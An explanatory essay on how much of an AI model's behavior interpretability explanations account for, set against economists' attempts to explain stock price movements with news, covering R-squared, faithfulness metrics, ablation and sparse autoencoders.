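# How much of a model's behavior do interpretability explanations account for?

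## What does it mean to explain a share of a model's behavior?

Interpretability research tries to explain why AI models produce the outputs they do. Engineers design how a model learns, but nobody writes the computation that results. A finished language model is a very large collection of unlabeled numbers, and researchers have to work out what those numbers do. Their explanations vary in form. An explanation can be a diagram of the components that copy a name from one sentence to the next, or the observation that a model tends to agree with whatever the user has just said.

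An explanation of a model's behavior can be correct and still account for very little of it. It may hold for only a handful of prompts, or describe one influence among dozens. Explanatory coverage is the share of a model's behavior that an explanation accounts for. Economists have long asked how much of the movement in stock returns they can explain, and the variables they can name usually account for only a small part. For AI, coverage matters for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that assurances based on partial understanding may fail unexpectedly.

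### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

Between input and output lies a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to that list. In the transformer, the design behind most current AI assistants, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the running total after layer ℓ is

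h(ℓ) = h(0) + Attn(1) + MLP(1) + … + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(0) is the list the model started with. Because the total is a plain sum, researchers can credit portions of it to particular components. The list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input is an activation.

A single unit in a model's activations often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to people. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that each seem to represent one recognizable concept, such as the color blue. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. Its nodes may be whole components or individual features.

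Researchers test the proposal by interfering with the network. In an ablation, they replace part of the computation with a neutral value or one taken from another run and see what changes. If the behavior disappears, it depended on that part, at least for the inputs in the test. In activation patching, they take one prompt on which the behavior occurs and an altered version on which it does not, then copy a single activation from the first run into the second. If the behavior returns, the activation carried the missing information. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a successful patch does not establish a unique cause, since several circuits may do the same job, and that a failed patch may only mean that the copied value did not fit with the other activations in the second run.

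### Mechanisms and words

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behavior by describing the model's internal variables and the causal paths between them. Zhao requires such an explanation to identify particular components or features, show how they fit together into a circuit, predict what happens on new examples, and be open to refutation by interventions. An explanation also applies only to a particular behavior and set of examples. For instance, explaining how a model copies a name in one family of prompts does not explain how it answers factual questions.

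A natural-language explanation can be a rule about the model's answers, a reason the model gives for an answer, or a description of the information in an activation. Far more people can read a sentence than a circuit diagram, but a sentence doesn't correspond to any obvious part of the network. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the behavior remains. To test a sentence in a comparable way, a person or a second model must first turn it into something measurable, such as a prediction of the next answer (the idea behind simulatability tests) or a rebuilt activation. The resulting score depends on that interpreter's skill as well as the sentence's content.

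Barez and colleagues point to work by Hewitt and colleagues suggesting that some meaningful internal computations may have no faithful description in human language. There are also few tools for checking verbal explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 papers that propose ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups of similar metrics. They found published use on natural-language explanations for only 2 of the groups, though they thought another 15 could be adapted.

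### R-squared and the fraction of variance explained

The most familiar way to state a share is R-squared, the share of the variance in an outcome that a set of explanatory variables accounts for. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. After someone has made predictions with the explanatory variables, some error remains, and the average squared error is the residual variance:

R-squared = 1 − residual variance / total variance

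If the outcome has a total variance of 4 and the predictions leave a residual variance of 3, R-squared is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Guessing the mean every time gives an R-squared of 0, perfect prediction gives 1, and doing worse than guessing the mean gives a negative value. In this example, the typical error on a single case, which is the square root of the variance, falls by only 13%, from 2 to about 1.73.

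The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, applies the same formula to a model's activations. Let h be the true activation, ĥ the version that an explanation manages to rebuild, and h̄ the mean activation over the inputs in question. Then

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. Barez and colleagues define the same ratio from the other side, as unexplained variance, and FVE is one minus their figure.

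FVE measures how much of the variance in activations an explanation recovers, but a model's behavior may depend on only a small part of those activations. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers that vary independently. The first has a variance of 3 and has no effect on whether the model answers yes or no. The second has a variance of 1 and determines the answer. An explanation that recovers only the second number leaves a residual variance of 3 out of 4, so its FVE is 0.25, even though it captures everything the answer depends on. An explanation that recovers only the first number has an FVE of 0.75 but is useless for predicting the answer. Real activations have thousands of entries and rarely separate this cleanly, but the formula doesn't rule out the same mismatch between FVE and behavior.

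### Fit and breadth

Explanatory coverage combines fit and breadth, which people often confuse. Fit is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's behavior on the inputs it applies to. Breadth is the share of inputs or behaviors it applies to.

If a model answers "yes" on 900 of 1,000 prompts and "no" on the rest, the rule "it always says yes" agrees with the model 90% of the time. But the rule explains none of the variation in the model's answers, because it predicts "yes" for every prompt. With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the rule's R-squared is −0.11. It is negative because the best constant guess is the mean, 0.9, and the rule guesses 1.

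The rule is still useful as a baseline for how much of the behavior one can predict or reproduce without the explanation. Suppose a second rule, which uses the content of the prompt, agrees with the model 95% of the time. It makes 50 errors where the baseline makes 100, so it removes half of them. Its R-squared is 1 − 0.05/0.09, or 0.44, where 0.05 is the residual and 0.09 is the total variance.

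Suppose that the 1,000 prompts are a fifth of the model's traffic and that the second rule doesn't cover the other 4,000. If "always yes" fails equally often on those, it makes 500 errors over all 5,000 prompts. The second rule removes 50 of them, or a tenth. Multiplying fit by breadth (one half times one fifth) gives the right answer here because the errors are spread evenly. If most of the "no" answers had come from the fifth that the rule covers, the rule would account for much more of the model's behavior as a whole.

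If the model picks its answers partly at random, no rule can match all of them. The ceiling is the best score any explanation could reach given that randomness. Suppose we find from repeated runs that even a perfect rule would miss 20 of the 1,000 answers. The ceiling is then 98%, and the second rule has covered 5 of the 8 percentage points between baseline and ceiling, or 62.5%.

| How one reports the second rule | Score |
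|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on the 1,000 prompts | 95% |
| Share of the reachable improvement over "always yes" | 62.5% |
| Share of the baseline's errors removed | 50% |
| R-squared | 0.44 |
| Share of the baseline's errors removed over all traffic | 10% |

Every row describes the same rule and the same model. A percentage means nothing until the behavior, inputs, measure of agreement, baseline and ceiling are specified.

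The share an explanation accounts for depends on which behavior is being explained, which is easy to overlook. A rule that predicts whether a model answers yes or no does badly if the behavior is the full wording of the answer. The share depends at least as much on the inputs. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), a study of image classifiers, divides the number of images an explanation applies to by the number of images in the behavior of interest. A single explanation could account for a large portion of the images in one behavior, but its share dropped significantly on a set that mixed several behaviors. Similarly, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successful mechanistic explanations of language models come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A good score on such a task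 doesn't show how much of the model's behavior in ordinary use the explanation covers.

A measure of agreement can depend on a threshold that the score doesn't show. To measure breadth, Barez and colleagues propose "behavioural coverage", the fraction of prompts on which ablating the identified components changes the output by at least a chosen amount τ. If τ is low, a circuit that accounts for only a small part of the effect on every prompt scores 100%, so coverage is informative only alongside a measure of fit.

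The same survey notes that many papers omit baselines, and it recommends comparisons with random components of matched size, among others. The choice of baseline can change how good an explanation looks. If a crude keyword rule already agreed with the model 94% of the time in the example above, the 95% rule would remove 10 of the keyword rule's 60 errors, a sixth instead of a half. A score that divides by the distance between baseline and ceiling also becomes unstable when that distance is small. Patching experiments often use a score of this form, with the altered prompt set to 0 and the original prompt set to 1, and its values can be well above 1 or below 0.

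Researchers have paid unequal attention to the two halves of coverage. Of the 41 metric groups in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, 18 directly address what they call fidelity, meaning whether an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. Only 2 address whether an explanation exists for every case that needs one. The review also found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good result.

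### Faithfulness, and why its measures disagree

An explanation can fit well and apply widely while getting the causes wrong. Suppose a model answers "no" whenever a prompt mentions a child, and nearly all such prompts in the test also mention a school. A rule saying that the model answers "no" to prompts about schools would fit the test results, but it would not be faithful, because it would not name the actual cause. Zhao treats faithfulness as the one requirement that cannot be sacrificed for the others, which include being readable to humans and covering examples beyond those used to find the explanation. A small, hand-labeled circuit may be readable but incomplete, and a huge one produced automatically may be faithful but impossible to read.

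Many papers report faithfulness as a number, and their numbers do not all measure the same thing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined how such numbers come about. They look at explanations of single outputs that either assign an importance to each part of the input or pick out a few parts as the reason. Faithfulness in their sense is accuracy about the model's behavior on a particular input, which is closer to fit than to a record of internal causes. They show that one can write a wide range of these scores in a single form, the faithfulness functional:

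Faith = A{ ℓ( s(x), s(x′) ) }, with x′ drawn from ν

Here s(x) is the model's score for the output in question on the original input x. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs x′ are compared with x. The assessment ℓ turns the model's scores on x and x′ into a number that measures how strongly the model's response supports the explanation. The aggregation rule A combines those numbers, usually by taking their mean. The explanation enters through ν or ℓ, for instance by determining which words to delete.

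They rebuilt eight published criteria this way. Some test whether the importance values match the score changes that follow when the input changes. Others delete the supposedly important parts and rate an explanation higher if the score falls a lot. The rest keep the important parts, or disturb only the unimportant ones, and rate an explanation higher if the score falls only a little.

These criteria can contradict one another, as a small constructed example shows. A model has four input features, all switched on, and a score of 20. Switching off the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance values to the features, and we grade each one on three criteria. Infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's importance value and the fall in score when that feature is switched off. Sufficiency is how much the score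 falls when only the two top-ranked features stay on, and comprehensiveness is how much it falls when those two are switched off. Lower is better for infidelity and sufficiency, and higher is better for comprehensiveness.

| Importance values | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

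A different explanation does best on each criterion, as shown in bold. The first explanation matches every single-feature effect exactly but comes last on the other two criteria because of how the features combine. Removing the first feature lowers the score by 12 points, yet keeping only the first and second features gives a score of just 1.

The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they do in practice. Shanklin and colleagues also cite some empirical evidence from Tomsett and colleagues, whose reliability tests found that metrics for saliency maps, which mark the influential regions of an image, do not measure a single shared notion of fidelity.

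They think the criteria all require an explanation to be accurate about the model's behavior, but differ over what they take the explanation to assert. A list of important words could mean that the answer depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it. Both readings are reasonable, and they call for different tests. On this view, better measurement can't settle which criterion is right in general, and the evaluator has to justify the choice by how the explanation will be used. That seems correct for the disagreements in the constructed case, where there is no measurement error.

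The functional covers tests that change a model's input, not the model itself, so it excludes ablation and patching. Those methods involve the same kinds of choices, though. Researchers who ablate a component must decide what value to replace it with, which output to measure, and how to average over prompts, and circuit scores depend on all of these choices. The functional also determines each criterion only up to scale and shift. That is enough to rank explanations, but turning a ranking into a share also requires a baseline to define zero and a ceiling to define a full score.

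### Shares of variance and shares of causes

An explanation can get a high variance-based score, such as R-squared, through correlation alone. The rule about schools, for example, would earn a high R-squared without naming a cause. This is the simplest of several reasons why an R-squared of 0.25 doesn't mean that an explanation has found a quarter of the causes. Probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a concept off a model's activations, have the same limitation because they can succeed on information that the model never uses.

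A cause that is the same on every prompt contributes nothing to R-squared, even if it is the most important fact about the model. Suppose the model often answers "yes" because training gave it a strong tendency to agree. That tendency is present on all 1,000 prompts, so it cannot explain why the model's answers differ between them.

The share can also change with the inputs even when the mechanism stays the same. If an outcome is the sum of a known influence with a variance of 1 and an unrelated disturbance with a variance of 3, R-squared is 1/4, or 0.25. If a more varied batch of prompts raises the variance of the known influence to 9, R-squared rises to 9/12, or 0.75, although the influence still has the same effect per unit.

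When causes interact, there may be no fact about how much each contributed. Shanklin and colleagues give an example from consumer credit, where US law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with Shapley values, which divide a total among factors by averaging what each adds over every possible order of adding them. In the example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect evenly, so the four factors receive 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 of the total 9.5. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower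 the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

The method makes the allotted shares add up to 100%. The effects of removing each factor alone are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, which add up to 142% of the total. Such a sum can also fall short of the total. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so testing single removals attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Neural networks contain this kind of redundancy. Barez and colleagues note that many model behaviors depend on several redundant pathways, so researchers can ablate a working part of a mechanism and see almost no change in the output.

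## How much of stock price movement can news explain?

Economists who try to explain past stock price movements have the advantage of already knowing what happened that day or month. Standard theory also limits the possible causes. A share is worth the future profits its owner can expect, discounted for delay and risk, so its price should change only when investors learn something about those profits or change the discount. An economist can list what investors learned in a given month and check how much of the return (the percentage change in price, plus dividends) the list accounts for.

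### News about the economy

In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) tested how much of the US stock market's movement economic news could explain. They used seven monthly series from 1926 to 1985: dividends, industrial production, the money supply, long-term and short-term interest rates, inflation, and stock market volatility. Investors can anticipate part of each month's figure, so the economists predicted each series from its own past values and those of the others, and treated the prediction error as that month's news. When they regressed returns on the seven errors, the R-squared was about 0.19 for the full period and about 0.15 for the years after 1945.

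These are adjusted R-squared figures, which correct for the fit that useless variables achieve by luck. With T observations and K estimated coefficients, including the constant,

adjusted R-squared = 1 − (1 − R-squared) × (T − 1)/(T − K)

If 12 variables give an R-squared of 0.20 on 60 months of data, the adjusted figure is about zero.

The prediction errors miss some news, because investors may learn something in June about August that doesn't yet show in the June figures. Cutler and colleagues therefore tried a looser method and regressed returns on past, current and future values of the same series. Past values alone explained less than 5% of the variance. Adding the current month's values raised this to between 14% and 29%, depending on how many past months they included. Adding the next two months' values raised it to between 29% and 39%.

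The last range is probably too high, because a fall in the market can itself reduce production a month or two later. The regression would then count an effect of the price movement as its explanation. With yearly data from 1871 to 1986, the R-squared exceeds 0.50, which Cutler and colleagues reject as almost surely too high for the same reason. They conclude that it is difficult to explain more than a third of the variance with economic news.

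Wars and elections don't appear in monthly statistics. To include them, Cutler and colleagues selected 49 events between 1941 and 1987 from the chronology in the *World Almanac*. Each was the lead story in the *New York Times*, and the paper's business section described it as affecting investors. On those days the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose or fell by 1.46% on average, compared with 0.56% across all days. It fell 6.62% on the Monday after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955. It moved only 0.44% when Kennedy defeated Nixon, and 0.02% after the killing of US Marines in Lebanon in 1983.

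Each of these days has as much variance as 6.4 ordinary days, so the 49 together have as much as about 314. That is less than 3% of the total for those 47 years. Major world events affect prices, but they are too rare to account for much of the movement.

Cutler and colleagues also worked backward from price moves to news, looking up what the *Times* had written about each of the 50 largest daily moves since 1946. Some moves had an obvious cause, such as the 5.38% fall when the Korean War broke out. For the crash of October 19, 1987, when the index lost 20.47%, the newspaper cited worry about the dollar and the trade deficit. For a fall of 6.73% in September 1946, it reported "no basic reason". For most of the 50 days, the economists judged that the news in the article was not particularly important, and they found no better explanation in the papers from the days before and after.

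### Newspapers' reasons for large moves

The economists Scott Baker, Nick Bloom, Steven Davis and Marco Sammon have since applied this second approach to far more data. They trained more than 45 people to read next-day newspaper articles about 8,019 jumps in 19 national stock markets and record the main reason each article gave (Davis 2025, *Text-Based Analyses of Stock Markets, Business Performance, and Policy Uncertainty*). In the US, they define a jump as any daily move of more than 2.5%. US jumps occurred on only 3.5% of trading days from 1900 to 2023, but those days account for half of the squared variation in returns.

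The readers found no explanation for 17.4% of US jumps since 1900, and for 10.5% of those since 1980. They attributed 35% of the jumps since 1980 to news about the wider economy, 14% to company earnings and 12% to monetary policy.

The project's figure of about 90% is the share of recent large moves for which a journalist had an explanation. The journalist wrote after the market had closed, knowing which way prices had gone and how far, and the project recorded what they believed had triggered the move. The project didn't test whether similar news on other days came with similar moves, or with no move at all. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well news explains price moves, and it doesn't necessarily contradict Cutler and colleagues.

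The news stories also conflict. For one jump, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that traders were baffled, while the *New York Times* credited good news about consumer spending. The project classes the 3.9% fall of October 22, 1987 as unexplained, but Cutler and colleagues list a *Times* explanation that cites an Iranian attack on a Kuwaiti oil terminal, falling markets abroad and analysts' predictions of lower prices. Davis and his co-authors allow for such conflicts by assigning several readers to each jump and scoring how clear the reason was.

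*Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (Songrun He, 2025) used a language model to match market jumps between 1997 and 2020 with news reports and sort them into five topics, such as macroeconomic news and geopolitical events. Investment strategies based on these topics did better than strategies based on randomly assigned ones, so the labels contain some information about returns. This test is stricter than judging whether a story sounds right, but it doesn't measure the share of all price movement that the topics explain.

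### The returns of single companies

Single stocks allow a sharper test, because economists can first set aside the movement that a stock shares with others and then look for company news in the rest. The usual tool is the market model,

r = a + b × m + e

where r is the stock's return, m is the market's return, a and b are constants that the regression estimates for each stock, and e is whatever is left over. Its R-squared is the share of the stock's variance that goes along with the market.

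In *R²*, Roll (1988) regressed the returns of large stocks on economy-wide influences and the returns of other stocks in the same industry. The average adjusted R-squared was about 0.35 with monthly returns and 0.20 with daily returns. In *Information Efficiency and Firm-Specific Return Variation*, Kelly (2014) reports that standard models do no better, explaining on average 29% of monthly and 17% of daily variation.

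Even these percentages overstate how much economists understand. When an airline's shares rise along with those of other airlines, Roll's regression counts the rise as explained, although nobody has said why airline shares rose.

Roll then tested whether company news causes the remaining movement, which a stock doesn't share with others. If it does, the regression should fit much better without the days that had company news. Roll removed all dates surrounding reports in the financial press, but the R-squared hardly improved, so stocks were about as hard to explain on days without news as on days with it. The news days did differ in some way, because removing them changed the kurtosis of the returns, a measure of how much extreme days contribute.

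### When the regression has the wrong shape

A low R-squared can also come from a poor model of a real cause, as with orange juice prices. Roll (1984) points out in *Orange Juice and Weather* that more than 98% of US frozen concentrated orange juice was produced around Orlando, Florida. Weather there strongly affects the crop and isn't affected by juice prices, so these prices should be among the easiest for economists to explain.

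Roll compared changes in the prices of juice futures (contracts for later delivery) with errors in temperature forecasts. The relation was statistically significant, but the R-squared was only 1% to 4%. Later writers often cited this result as evidence that prices move for no good reason, although Roll had not drawn that conclusion.

*Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?* (Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues, 2003) showed that the regression had used the wrong relation between temperature and returns. Cold harms the orange crop only when the temperature falls below freezing. An unexpected drop from 80 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit does nothing to the oranges, while a drop from 30 to 25 is devastating. Below freezing, the damage accelerates with each degree until the fruit is lost, after which further cold makes no difference. A model that allowed for this explained about 50% of the variance in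 returns around freezing temperatures. Freezing days make up 4.5% of winter days but account for two-thirds of the winter variance.

A straight-line regression can miss an effect this strong. In a hypothetical example, 45 of 1,000 winter days are freezing, and temperature surprises vary as much on those days as on the others. On freezing days, each degree of unexpected cold raises the price by 1%, and nothing else affects it. On the other 955 days, temperature has no effect, and unrelated events account for a third of the total variance in price changes. A regression over all the days fits a single slope of 0.045% per degree, the average effect. Its R-squared is 0.03, close to what Roll found. A rule that applies the 1% effect only on freezing days has an R-squared of 0.67.

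The improved model explains half of the variance on days that account for two-thirds of the winter total, so it explains only a third of winter variance. Winter accounts for only a little over half of the year's variance. Boudoukh and colleagues looked for other news and found that over 40% of autumn variance falls on the single day in October when the US Department of Agriculture publishes its first forecast of the crop. Those forecast days and the freezing days together make up 1.5% of all days but account for 41% of all variance. That 41% is an upper limit on what the two kinds of news could explain on those days, since other things may also have moved the price.

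### Separating relevant news from the rest

Roll's test on company news had its own weakness, because much of what the financial press prints about a company tells investors nothing new. *Which News Moves Stock Prices?* (Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) repeated the test using software that identifies specific events in news stories, such as an acquisition, a lawsuit or a change in an analyst's recommendation, and the company each event concerns. The software used 4,411 rules to match companies to events. It processed more than 1.9 million Dow Jones stories about S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2009 and found a relevant event in only about half of them.

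| Type of day for a company | Share of all days | Variance relative to a day without news (median stock) | Market-model R-squared (median stock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 57% | 1 | 33% |
| News, but no identified event | 30% | 1.2 | 30% |
| News of an identified event | 13% | 2.2 | 16% |

The theory predicts a low R-squared in the last column for days with important company news, because the stock then moves by itself instead of with the market. The first two rows are nearly alike, which is the result that had puzzled Roll. The drop he had expected appears once the researchers set aside stories that report no event. New events also mattered more than repeated ones. Days with fresh news of an event had 2.2 times the variance of days without news, compared with 1.5 times for days with follow-up coverage of the same kind of event.

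These results are good evidence that earlier researchers measured news badly, but they don't show that news explains most movement. If the median ratios in the table held for every stock, days with an identified event would contain about 23% of the total variance. Part of that would have occurred anyway, since prices also move on days without news. Counting only the excess over the variance of a day without news lowers the figure to about 13%.

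### Private information or noise

Suppose a fund learns that two companies are about to merge and buys shares in one of them. The price rises before any public report, so news can't explain the rise. Private information like this can reach the price only through trading, whereas companies can publish news when the market is closed, so comparing trading hours with overnight roughly separates the two. In *Information, trading, and volatility* (2019), Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues found that identified news accounts for 49.6% of company-specific volatility overnight, but only 12.4% during trading hours.

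Private information would explain why so little of the price movement during trading hours matches any news. Noise trading, which is buying and selling for reasons unrelated to a company's value, would explain it too. Economists disagree about which matters more, so they interpret a low R-squared differently.

Morck, Yeung and Yu (2013), in *R2 and the Economy*, see it as a sign of health when stocks move independently of the market, because they think this happens when investors keep learning about individual companies, whether from public announcements or their own research. They cite evidence that in US industries where stocks move more independently, current returns track future changes in earnings more closely. Across countries, the average market-model R-squared tends to be lower where incomes are higher. It tends to be higher where regulators restrict short selling, which means selling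 borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Such restrictions keep people with bad news about a company from trading on it.

Kelly doubts that private information can account for most of the remainder, because stocks with a low R-squared are typically small, young and expensive to trade, and few analysts follow them. If traders' private research explained their price movements, these stocks should be easy to research and cheap to trade. Kelly also used the daily numbers of buy and sell orders to estimate how often some traders in a stock knew something others didn't. This happened on about 30% of days for stocks with a high R-squared and only 15% for stocks with a low one, the opposite of what we would expect if private information explained the remainder.

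Kelly found that about half of a stock's company-specific variance fell on days when private information was likely. When Kelly instead added the estimated likelihood to the regression, it explained at most another 13% of the variation in returns. The two numbers differ so much partly because the first includes all the variance on those days, whatever caused it. Kelly concluded that both private information and other sources move prices, and the evidence supports that better than the view that private information explains everything or nothing. *Inside Information and Public News* similarly finds that most movement remains unexplained after controlling for public and private information together, which leaves noise or overly simple pricing models as the likely reasons.

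There is some direct evidence for noise. A closed-end fund is a company that only owns other securities, so anyone can add up what it is worth. Yet its shares trade above or below that value, and Cutler and colleagues note that the gaps are hard to link to fundamentals. The text-analysis study from 2012 found that extreme price moves tend to reverse if no identifiable event accompanied them, and to continue slightly if one did. A move that soon reverses probably wasn't caused by information about the company.

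Cutler and colleagues also suggest how small disturbances could grow into large price changes. If most investors accept the current price as a fair guide to value and don't make their own estimates, the few who trade on their own opinions can move it a long way. The crash of October 1987 fits this idea, because the owners of most shares didn't trade while prices collapsed.

They admit that nobody can refute the claim that prices respond to information researchers cannot see. They doubt that this explains large swings in the whole market, because news important enough to cause one would almost surely leave traces in official statistics or the press. The argument is weaker for a single company, because only a handful of people may know about a merger. Economists can therefore narrow down how much of an individual stock's movement hidden information might explain, but they cannot rule out that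 it explains some.

### A live test with language models

If part of the problem is that economists measure news badly, a system that reads the full text of an announcement should explain price moves better than a count of news stories does. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, tested this on earnings announcements, when companies report their profits and managers usually discuss them with analysts on a call. The standard explanation for the price move that follows is the earnings surprise, the gap between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts.

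Past announcements would make a poor test because a model may have been trained on text that reveals what happened to the stock, a problem called look-ahead bias. Training a model only on documents from before a date such as 2015 doesn't fully solve this. Koijen and Levy point out that such a model would still rely on the transformer design, which nobody had published at the time, and on hardware that didn't exist. So they ran their test live in late 2025. *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs* (LeCompte, 2026) gives the sample as 1,849 announcements. The models received a transcript of the earnings call, or a summary about 28 times shorter, and predicted how the stock would move around the announcement.

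| Basis for the explanation | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Standard benchmarks, without language models | 8% |
| Earnings surprise and a model's reading of a summary | 11–15% |
| Earnings surprise and a model's reading of the full transcript | 11–16% |
| Best result, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with a learned rulebook | 17–19% |

The best system more than doubled the explained share, but over 80% of the variance remained unexplained. Chicago Booth's article on the work, *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*, reports slightly different numbers, about 5% for the earnings surprise alone and 17% for the best models. Its subtitle rounds the 17% up to 20%.

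One of two ways Koijen and Levy tried to improve the models' instructions was GEPA, an optimization method that rewrites a prompt based on where earlier versions succeeded and failed. During training, it cut the average squared error by about 30%, mainly by removing bias, but did little to increase the share of variance explained. The models' predictions had been too optimistic about good results, and the rewritten prompt instructed the models to assume that investors had already expected strong growth.

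Error can fall by that much while R-squared stays the same. Suppose returns have a variance of 100, and a model's predictions leave an error variance of 85. If every prediction is also 6 points too high, the average squared error is 85 + 36 = 121. Removing the bias cuts it by 30%, to 85. But a regression of returns on the predictions has an R-squared of 0.15 both before and after, because its constant term absorbs the 6 points. R-squared computed directly from the predictions, without fitting a regression, would rise from −0.21 to 0.15. The improvement is useful to anyone who needs accurate forecasts, but it doesn't further explain why one stock rose and another fell.

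The second method, agentic context engineering (ACE), builds a rulebook from past successes and mistakes, and it raised R-squared more. Under one rule, the model should give a company that isn't yet profitable a score near the bottom of its scale if revenue grew by more than 30% but losses didn't shrink. People can read such rules and check them against new announcements. The rules improved predictions, but that doesn't establish that investors reasoned the same way.

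Nobody knows how much of the price movement in this test could be explained, because an announcement can't be repeated to see how much the reaction would vary. Koijen and Levy expect the maximum to be far above the 2% to 8% that researchers had reached before. They have opened the test to outside entrants, and more than 200 people had joined by July 2026. Newer models may explain more.

The models in this test were given the announcement but not the price move, a stricter condition than that of the journalists who explained market jumps. Predicting the move before the announcement is harder still. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested language-model trading agents on this task before 598 scheduled earnings announcements by large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The agents made each decision once with the company's name and once without it, which helps separate reasoning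 from recall. Their only edge came from memorized training data, so an agent that seems to predict a stock's reaction in 2020 may be recalling it.

### From markets to neural networks

The difference between hindsight and forecasting also applies to AI models. A researcher who has seen a model's answer can nearly always find something in the prompt that seems to account for it, just as a journalist can nearly always find news that seems to explain a day's market move. A better test is to hide the answer and check whether the explanation predicts it. The prompts must also be new to whoever makes the prediction, because otherwise a high score may come from memory.

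Finance also shows the risk of choosing which cases to study. People try to explain large market jumps partly because they are large, and interpretability researchers may likewise pick prompts on which a behavior is especially clear. Studying a few striking cases makes sense only if they account for much of the total variance, as the freezing days in Florida did.

Roll's regression on industry returns closely resembles using one activation in a neural network to predict another. The prediction may be almost perfect only because both activations depend on the same earlier computation. Averaging a component's effect over ordinary prompts can also mislead researchers, because a component that matters only in rare circumstances, as temperature does for oranges, will look unimportant.

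In networks, however, researchers can address these problems. Nobody can replay October 19, 1987 without the worry about the trade deficit, but ablation and patching can show whether one activation in a network depends on another that moves with it. If a component seems to matter only in certain circumstances, researchers can create those circumstances as often as they need. A model with fixed weights also stays the same while researchers study it, whereas markets change as investors adopt new methods, which may erode the patterns that someone has just explained.

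Private information in the stock market has no equivalent in a language model. The prompt and the weights determine the probabilities of the next token, and researchers can record every number computed along the way. The only sizable noise comes from choosing a token at random, and researchers can avoid it by explaining the probabilities instead. When an explanation leaves 80% of the variance unaccounted for, the missing part lies in numbers they could have recorded. They may have described the wrong features or combined the right ones incorrectly, or the computation may have no description short enough for people to use.

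Only people who have the weights and the full input have this advantage. Someone who sees only a commercial model's replies is in much the same position as an economist studying a stock, because they cannot check the model's activations and may not know what hidden instructions the company has added to the prompt.

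## How much of a model's performance survives when its activations are replaced by readable features?

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to interpret a model's activations. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can then put the rewritten activation back into the model and measure how well the model still predicts text.

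### Training and inserting a sparse autoencoder

Given an activation h, the SAE's encoder computes a score for every feature in the dictionary, and a further rule sets nearly all of the scores to zero. The decoder stores a direction for each feature and adds up these directions, weighted by the scores:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here n is the number of features, zᵢ is the score of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² and leaves the language model unchanged. The features are learned rather than specified in advance, so researchers work out what a feature seems to represent by reading the passages on which it is active.

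Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept only the k highest scores for each token. Earlier designs had penalized large scores instead, which also shrank the scores of features that belonged in the sum. The team trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations from a single layer, about five-sixths of the way through the network.

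A small reconstruction error means little without the dictionary size n and the number of active features k. If k is close to the number of entries in the activation, reconstruction is trivial. Gao and colleagues also point out that an infinitely large dictionary could store a separate direction for every possible activation. A single active feature could then reconstruct any activation perfectly without explaining it.

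To score an SAE, researchers run the language model up to the layer the SAE was trained on, replace the activation at every token with the SAE's reconstruction of it, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They compare the model's cross-entropy loss with and without this replacement. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The correct token typically has a probability of e⁻², or about 14%, at a loss of 2 nats and about 5% at 3 nats.

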